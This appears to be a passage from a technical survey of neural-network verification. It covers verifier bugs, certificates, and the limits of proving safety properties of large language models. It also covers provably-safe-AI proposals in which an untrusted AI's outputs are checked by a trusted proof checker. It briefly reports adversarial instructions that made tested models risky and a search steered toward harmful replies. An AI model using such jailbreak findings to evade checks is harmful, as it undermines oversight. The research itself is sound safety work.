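In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in image-like classification tasks by training small networks to misclassify chosen points but classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, 206 in 26 networks. Any proof that no counterexample exists in one of these cases is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages.

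| Tool | Queries with a hidden counterexample | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

All the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. In layers that average the values in a small moving window, the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. It returned wrong bounds without a warning for networks where this was false. Its developers have fixed the bug. Comparing the two tools' answers would not have revealed it, so checking an answer with a tool that has separate code is much more useful.

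Marabou's errors occurred on vision transformers and on a network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspect that the errors come from its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

A verifier that leaves most queries undecided has few chances to give a false proof, so giving none on this test is weaker evidence that its answers are correct. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it also found none of the planted counterexamples. On the two simplest kinds of convolutional network, it proved only 25% and 12.5% of the comparable queries without a planted counterexample.

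### Exact arithmetic for quantized networks

Quantization replaces a network's real numbers with whole numbers that use few bits, so that the network can run on cheap hardware. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order as long as no number grows too large for its bits. A verifier can therefore model every rounding step exactly.

A verifier has to check a quantized network at the number of bits actually in use. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) showed that adding bits can destroy robustness as well as restore it, because the rounded value can jump from one side of the true value to the other. For example, 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three. If a class with this score needs more than 0.3 to win, it wins with one digit, loses with two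 and wins again with three. In a seven-neuron example, the paper reports an attack on the two-digit version of a network near an input where the one-digit, three-digit and real-number versions were all robust.

One method translates each addition, multiplication and rounding step into operations on bits and passes the resulting formula to a logic solver. On a digit classifier with 890 neurons and 6 to 10 bits per number, computing an attack took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes and up to 16 hours. Even that speed required adding each neuron's terms in a balanced tree. When the terms were added in a simple chain, every query above 6 bits timed out.

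Verifying the real-number network instead of the quantized one would have wrongly proved some properties and wrongly refuted others. When Giacobbe and colleagues compared Reluplex's answers with the quantized networks' true behaviour, false conclusions became more common as the number of bits fell. In a network that predicts students' mathematics grades, using fewer bits also increased the largest possible difference between the predicted grades of two students who differ only in gender.

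### Certificates for proofs

A verifier can also return evidence that a separate, much simpler program checks. The verifier's size and complexity then matter less, because only the checker has to be correct.

Marabou can produce such certificates, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes. Each certificate is a proof tree with the same shape as the verifier's tree of cases. Each final case includes coefficients for combining its linear inequalities into a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such coefficients exist whenever the inequalities have no common solution.

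For example, the certificate that y ≤ 2.5 for the two-input network has to show that y > 2.5 is impossible in each of the proof's three cases.

- If h₁ < 0, the relaxation gives y ≤ x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1. Adding ½ times the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 and ½ times −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If both are at least 0, then y = 2x₁. Adding 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

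The certificate consists of the tree and the multipliers (½, ½), (1, 1) and 2. The checker confirms that the cases cover all inputs, that the relaxation is valid and that the sums are right. It doesn't need to search or divide. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false proof, the sums in at least one final case will not give a contradiction, and the checker will warn the user.

The main drawback of certificates is their size, which grows with the number of splits and so can be exponential in the number of neurons. Short certificates for every true property would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists consider unlikely. Producing certificates also slows the verifier down, because some of its optimisations do not support them and must be switched off.

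Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Researchers have therefore written a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the replacement's exact arithmetic and its several checking modes, which trade reliability against speed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) adds formal guarantees for the program, including a proof that it uses Farkas' lemma correctly. Even a perfect check of a certificate establishes the property only for the real-number network, not for the deployed one.

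*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening certificates by merging neurons with similar bounds and replacing their contribution to the next layer with an interval. The certificate then has two parts, one proving the property for the resulting smaller network and one proving that this network's outputs include all those of the original.

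In the two-input network, ReLU(h₂) always lies between 0 and 2. Replacing it with that interval leaves a smaller network that has one ReLU and an output of at most 4. That bound would prove y ≤ 5, but to prove y ≤ 2.5 the method would have to put the neuron back. To save effort, the method produces a certificate only after an ordinary run has found that the property holds for the smaller network. Elboher and colleagues call this work preliminary and leave its evaluation to future work, so nobody has yet measured the saving.

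Certificates work better for binarized networks, whose arithmetic has no rounding errors. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a logic solver and an approximate counter that handle "at least R inputs agree" rules directly. They also developed certificates that contain such rules and a checker that is proved correct. On a set of robustness queries, they obtained fully certified answers for 99% of yes-or-no queries and 86% of counting queries, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods. The new methods were also 9 times as fast for yes-or-no queries and 218 times as fast for counting. Both speedups are relative to other certified methods, so they do not show how much time certification adds. During development, the certificates exposed a bug in the new solver.

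Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates for proofs as a longer-term goal of VNN-COMP. Until then, a competition proof counts as correct unless someone refutes it.

### Verifiers that are proved correct

Proving the verifier itself correct removes the need for a certificate with every answer, but it is feasible only if the program is simple. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives such a proof for a verifier based on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

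Each weight matrix has an operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. Multiplying the norms therefore gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. In the two-input network, W₁ stretches every vector by √2 and W₂ by at most √2, so y changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs. For a classifier, the program computes a bound L for the difference between each pair of scores. It certifies an answer for all input changes of Euclidean length up to ε if the winning score leads every other score by more than ε times that pair's L.

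The bound must never be too low, but power iteration, the usual method of estimating operator norms, does not guarantee this. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), starting from (1, 1), the first two estimates are 2.24 and 2.98, while the norm is 3. A certifier that used 2.98 would accept a lead of 2.99 against input changes of length 1, although such a change could shift the difference between the scores by 3.

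Tobler and colleagues also found flaws in an existing certifier's code. For one digit classifier, it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of length 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug led it to certify any output whose scores were all equal, and rounding could make it compute a Lipschitz bound of zero.

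Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The program uses exact fractions and a slower method that always gives an upper bound on the norm. It computes the Lipschitz bounds once, so checking each later answer takes only a few comparisons. The larger burden is human effort. They cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, and they add that some floating-point issues remain.

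The certifier also covers only fully connected ReLU networks. Its single bound for the whole input space is usually much looser than the bounds CROWN computes for a small box, so the certifier suits networks whose training kept the Lipschitz bounds small. A verifier as complex as α,β-CROWN would be far harder to prove correct.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

A checker cannot determine whether a property expresses what its author meant. Local robustness, for example, assumes that every image in the box around x₀ belongs to the same class as x₀. If the box around a 0 also contains images that people would read as a 6, a perfect classifier must give different answers within the box. A proof that the network classifies every image in the box as a 0 would then show that it misclassifies those images.

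In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often a counterexample is a false alarm, meaning that the network's new answer is reasonable. They ran α,β-CROWN on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers and used a group of 9 or 13 other classifiers in place of a human expert. They counted a label as reasonable if about 30% of the group gave it. By this test, 6.9% of the counterexamples for digits and 1.95% of those for CIFAR-10 were false alarms.

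The researchers then inspected the counterexamples for one network of each kind by eye. They counted 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples for digits (11%, although the paper's summary gives 12.86%) and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10 (about 6%). They examined only counterexamples, so these figures do not show how many successful proofs cover a box that contains images of two classes.

To reduce false alarms, Afzal and colleagues let the group of classifiers assign several acceptable labels to the original image, for example 1 and 7, and require only that the network's answer stay within that set. On the digit network they inspected, false alarms fell to 3.2% and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307. But this weaker property also permits a network to answer 7 for an image that is plainly a 1.

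### What a trustworthy report contains

A verification report should include enough information for a reader to repeat the proof, or at least to find out whether a later bug report affects it.

- The exact model file, with a checksum that lets the reader confirm that the product uses the same file.
- The arithmetic in deployment, including the number format, hardware, software version and number of inputs processed at once. The report should also say whether the verifier's bounds cover rounding on that system.
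- The property file that the verifier read, not only a description in words. For image classifiers, someone who knows the subject should have looked at altered images from the edge of the box.
- The version and settings of the verifier and of the libraries it uses. With these, a reader can tell whether a proof for a network with averaging layers predates the repair of auto_LiRPA.
- The certificate, with the name of the checker and the arithmetic it uses. If the verifier cannot produce one, a second proof from a tool with separate code is the next best evidence.

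## What can be proved about a large language model

Every verification report needs a model file and a property file. A deployed language model has a model file, but nobody knows how to write a property file for the properties that matter most. Simpler properties can be written as formulas, but they are still hard to prove because of the number of prompts, the model's operations and its size.

### Harm has no formula

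A verifier needs a condition ψ that a program can evaluate. To prove that a model never gives harmful advice, ψ would have to sort all sequences of tokens into harmful and harmless ones. The tokens alone don't contain enough information for that. For example, whether "Take two tablets every four hours" is dangerous advice depends on the medicine, and may also depend on whether the patient is an adult or a small child.

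Researchers therefore replace a definition of harm with an oracle, a program that accepts or rejects each reply. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) allows the oracle to be anything from a search for forbidden words to a second language model, provided it always gives the same verdict on the same reply. The paper states that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that its guarantees are relative to the chosen oracle. If the oracle wrongly accepts one harmful reply in ten, the model could still write those replies even after a proof that the oracle accepts everything it writes.

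Other properties do have an agreed formula. One is that a film-review classifier gives the same label when synonyms replace some of the words. Another is that a particular token's score stays below a set limit for all inputs near a given one. Proving either one gives little assurance of safety. A model that recommends the same fatal dose however a user words the question is robust to synonyms, and a limit on one token's score does not stop the model from giving the same advice in other words.

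### The number of prompts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, or about 10⁴⁷⁰.

Synonym queries cover a tiny part of this set. If 20 words of a review each have four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion. That is still too many to run one by one, so a verifier can enclose the numerical vectors that represent the words in a box or ball and bound the output over the whole region. Most points in the region correspond to no word. A small region may contain no word except the original, and the proof then covers no other text that a user could type.

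### Softmax, normalisation and long inputs

The region then passes through operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Standard attention averages the words' values, using weights that softmax calculates from their scores. Suppose two words both have the value 10 and their scores lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average is always 10. But each weight can lie between 0.12 and 0.88, and a verifier that bounds the weights separately has to allow both to be low or both to be high, so it gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6 for the average. With 100 words instead of two, the same calculation gives a range from 1.4 to 69.

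A verifier can avoid this loss by bounding the weighted average as a whole. Raising one score always moves the average towards that word's value, so the extremes occur where every score is at one of its limits. In the example, this gives exactly 10. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises softmax exactly to tighten transformer verification, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to refine the relaxation. An exact bound for one softmax is not exact for the whole layer, because the scores and the values depend on the same words.

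Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. The vector (a, −a) has mean 0 and standard deviation a, so for any positive a the result is (1, −1). But interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately, so if a lies between 0.1 and 1, it places the first entry between 0.1 and 10. A large model repeats both operations in dozens of layers, so the looseness accumulates.

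*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) measures this looseness. The paper certifies edits that remove one skill from a network and preserve others, for all inputs in a ball. On a toy ReLU network, an exact solver finds the largest radius at which the claim holds, and CROWN certifies the same radius. No exact solver can handle a transformer with softmax and layer normalisation, so for transformers the paper reports both the certified radius and the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds. The true radius lies between these two.

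### Size

The language models that Wadhwa and colleagues tested have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The largest of these has about 900,000 times as many as the small vision transformers in the 2025 competition. The largest open-weight models have a trillion or more.

Stable ReLUs can make even a large network easy to verify because they act as linear functions. Softmax is never linear, so every attention layer loosens the bounds somewhat. So far, researchers have applied bound propagation to GPT-2 only one layer at a time.

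### Bounds for a single prompt

A verifier can handle much larger models if it runs the model instead of bounding its layers, and checks only one prompt. Because a language model samples each token from a distribution it computes, the verifier's task is then to determine the probability of a bad reply. The exact probability of any particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

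*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) arranges all possible replies in a tree that branches at every token. A tree for replies of L tokens from a vocabulary of V has about Vᴸ leaves, regardless of the number of parameters. No program can visit them all, but the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds add up to a lower limit on the total probability of harm. If it finds three with probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, the total is at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need hundreds of thousands of replies on average to find one of these, and until then its lower limit would be zero.

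To find harmful replies quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations over example harmful replies and, separately, over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that makes harmful text more likely, and the search favours tokens that lie in that direction. A poorly chosen direction makes the search less productive, but it cannot make the lower limit false, because the program adds up the probabilities that the unaltered model assigns.

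BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, also gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. At each step, it works on the most probable reply that is still unfinished or unchecked. Suppose a model starts its reply with "No" (probability 0.9) or "Yes" (0.1), and the oracle accepts a bare "No" but rejects a bare "Yes".

1. After "No", the model stops with probability 0.8, so the complete reply "No" has probability 0.72. The remaining 0.18 is spread thinly over many longer replies.
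2. The oracle accepts "No". The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore at least 0.72.
3. After "Yes", the model stops with probability 0.6, so the complete reply "Yes" has probability 0.06. The oracle rejects it, which limits the probability of an acceptable reply to 0.94.

After three runs of the model, the probability of a violation must lie between 6% and 28%. If the user tolerates at most 5%, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other search order resolves all replies above a given probability in fewer runs.

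The verifier BEAVER was used to test five open-weight models for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget. Another test drew prompts at random from a set of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same request. For every model and every task, at least 42% of these instructions made the model risky, with 95% confidence.

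Certifying a prompt as risky is much easier than certifying it as safe. If the user tolerates a 5% chance of a violation, a certificate of risk needs violations with a total probability just above 5%, while a certificate of safety needs acceptable replies that add up to 95%. When replies are long, the probability is spread over too many of them to reach that total. Even if the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely reply of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 0.00003.

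The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, so a certificate that omits the temperature does not fully specify the property. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one prompt and found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. BEAVER's bounds apply to a temperature of 1.

### Guarantees about a filter

Some guarantees concern a program around the model. The simplest case is a filter that withholds every reply containing a word from a list. A short proof about a few lines of code shows that users never see these words, whichever language model is behind the filter. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a second model, the guardrail, to steer the choice of tokens while the language model writes, and computes an upper limit on the risk of an unsafe reply. The limit holds with high probability under certain assumptions and for a given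 configuration of the system.

This is useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. But Wadhwa and colleagues point out that if the weights are public, an adversary can remove the filter. The table therefore lists separately what each guarantee applies to.

| Work | Guarantee is about | Property | Inputs covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2025 | Vision transformers with up to 76,000 parameters | The class stays the same | One image, each pixel changed by up to 1/255 | 62.5% of 200 queries decided |
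| Ladner and Althoff (2026) | Single layers of GPT-2 | A readable substitute stays close to the layer | Inputs near one sentence | Large differences in later layers; retraining one substitute cut the proved difference by about 90% |
| *Certified Mechanistic Edits* | An edited transformer with softmax | An edit removes or preserves a skill | A ball of inputs | Certified radii, none above the attack radius |
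| Nazeri and colleagues | Replies of large language models | An oracle detects harm | One prompt | Lower limits above zero on the probability of harm |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Replies of five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | An oracle accepts the reply | One prompt | Up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts certified as with sampling |
| *C-SafeGen* | A language model together with its guardrail | The reply is unsafe | A given configuration | Upper limits on the risk, with high probability |

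None of these results proves that a language model of current size is safe for all prompts, even if "safe" means only that an imperfect oracle classifies the model's outputs as safe.

### Proving things about what the model writes

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to avoid the problem by verifying what an AI produces. They expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for formal verification. The AI would instead write ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets a specification. Humans would control the specification, with AI help. Secure hardware would check the proof and run only programs with a valid one.

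The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language MetaMath. People who distrust the AI can read the checker and don't need to understand the proof.

If an AI cannot write the required program directly, a network could learn the task first, and another program could then extract the algorithm from the network. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a small example. A recurrent network learned to add binary numbers, an automated method turned what it had learned into Python code, and a proof in the language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers only the extracted code, and the network could still make a mistake on some long number, so the user has to run the code instead of the network.

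In 2023 the missing part was an AI that could write long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The same ability applies to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit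 normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

The Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

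Each of these theorems has the same form as a query about a neural network, with a set of inputs X and a condition ψ. X is far larger than the set of prompts. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million files under 64 megabytes, compared with 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. So a huge number of inputs does not in itself prevent a proof.

Ordinary code is easier to reason about because it has structure that a proof can follow. For example, a loop might copy n bytes into an n-byte buffer using a counter i that starts at 0. Each pass writes to position i and then adds 1 to i, and the loop stops when i reaches n. So i is below n at every write, and the loop never writes past the end of the buffer. This argument holds for every n and all possible contents. A language model's weights may contain regularities that would support such short arguments, but so far researchers have found usable ones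 only in tiny networks trained on mathematical tasks.

The property was also easy to state. Programmers agree that a library should not crash, and the fuzz tests already expressed this in code.

The theorems assume a model of the computer with a RISC-V processor, a simplified Linux and a fixed amount of memory. RISC-V has a simpler instruction set than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. The proof is about the binary file, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

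### Why these proofs don't cover the model

A theorem about a library that Claude wrote covers the library's code, the processor and the inputs, but not Claude. The great advantage of the method is that the checker would accept the same proof from a student or a hostile AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. But because the checker examines only the proof, a valid proof is no evidence about what the model will do next, and a model that wrote a flawless library could still give dangerous medical advice in its next reply.

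The proof also does not constrain anything that the specification omits. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A library that never crashes may still compute wrong results or send data to a stranger. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's proofs do not show the libraries to be free of other bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, argues that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce. If the model writes the specification as well as the code, someone still has to check that the specification requires the right thing.

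One could apply the method to the software that runs a language model and prove that it multiplies the weights and activations as specified. That would rule out some security holes and calculation errors. A model with bad weights could still give harmful replies, because the proof would only show that the software calculated them correctly.

### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal extends beyond software to DNA synthesis machines that would not operate, and drones that could not fly, without a proof of safety. Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while our models of the physical world are approximate.

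Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software's code would not cause it to fail. The proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

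Biology is harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas Dickson estimates that predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating a whole human body for years. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection to proofs about DNA, although the speaker favours using AI to write verified software. Dickson adds that a chatbot user who receives a proof over the internet cannot tell whether the system answering is the one the proof describes.

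One reply to Dickson's post calls this unfair because some of the proposals are much narrower. A machine that provably cannot synthesise listed pathogens needs only the list and a reliable way to compare sequences against it, not a simulation of the human body. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, but it may still be well worth having.

In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replies that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones for verification. He says he wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. An untrusted AI would submit a design with a proof, and a trusted checker would decide whether to use it. Another participant accepts that such proofs can show what a program does, but doubts that they can show it harms nothing else. A program might send a series of innocent requests that happens to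 trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program could reach.

Omohundro also relayed a forecast in 2024 that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem bears it out. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted that it would help as much with models of the world. The rules of mathematics and compiled programs are completely known, so success there is little evidence that AI can help model viruses or voters.

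### ARIA's revised programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards verified software. Its original plan included developing specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools, and deploying AI in physical settings with quantitative safety guarantees to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chat access.

ARIA dropped the specialised systems and cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications. It says that frontier AI advanced faster than expected, and that developers have made high-risk AI openly available, which it had hypothesised they might not do. Existing projects in physical applications continue to their scheduled end.

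Under the thesis ARIA updated in May 2026, the programme is building an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified code, control systems and models. It will demonstrate the toolkit mainly in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for others to attack them. The programme aims to verify what AI agents produce, and its aims do not include a proof about the weights of a general-purpose language model.
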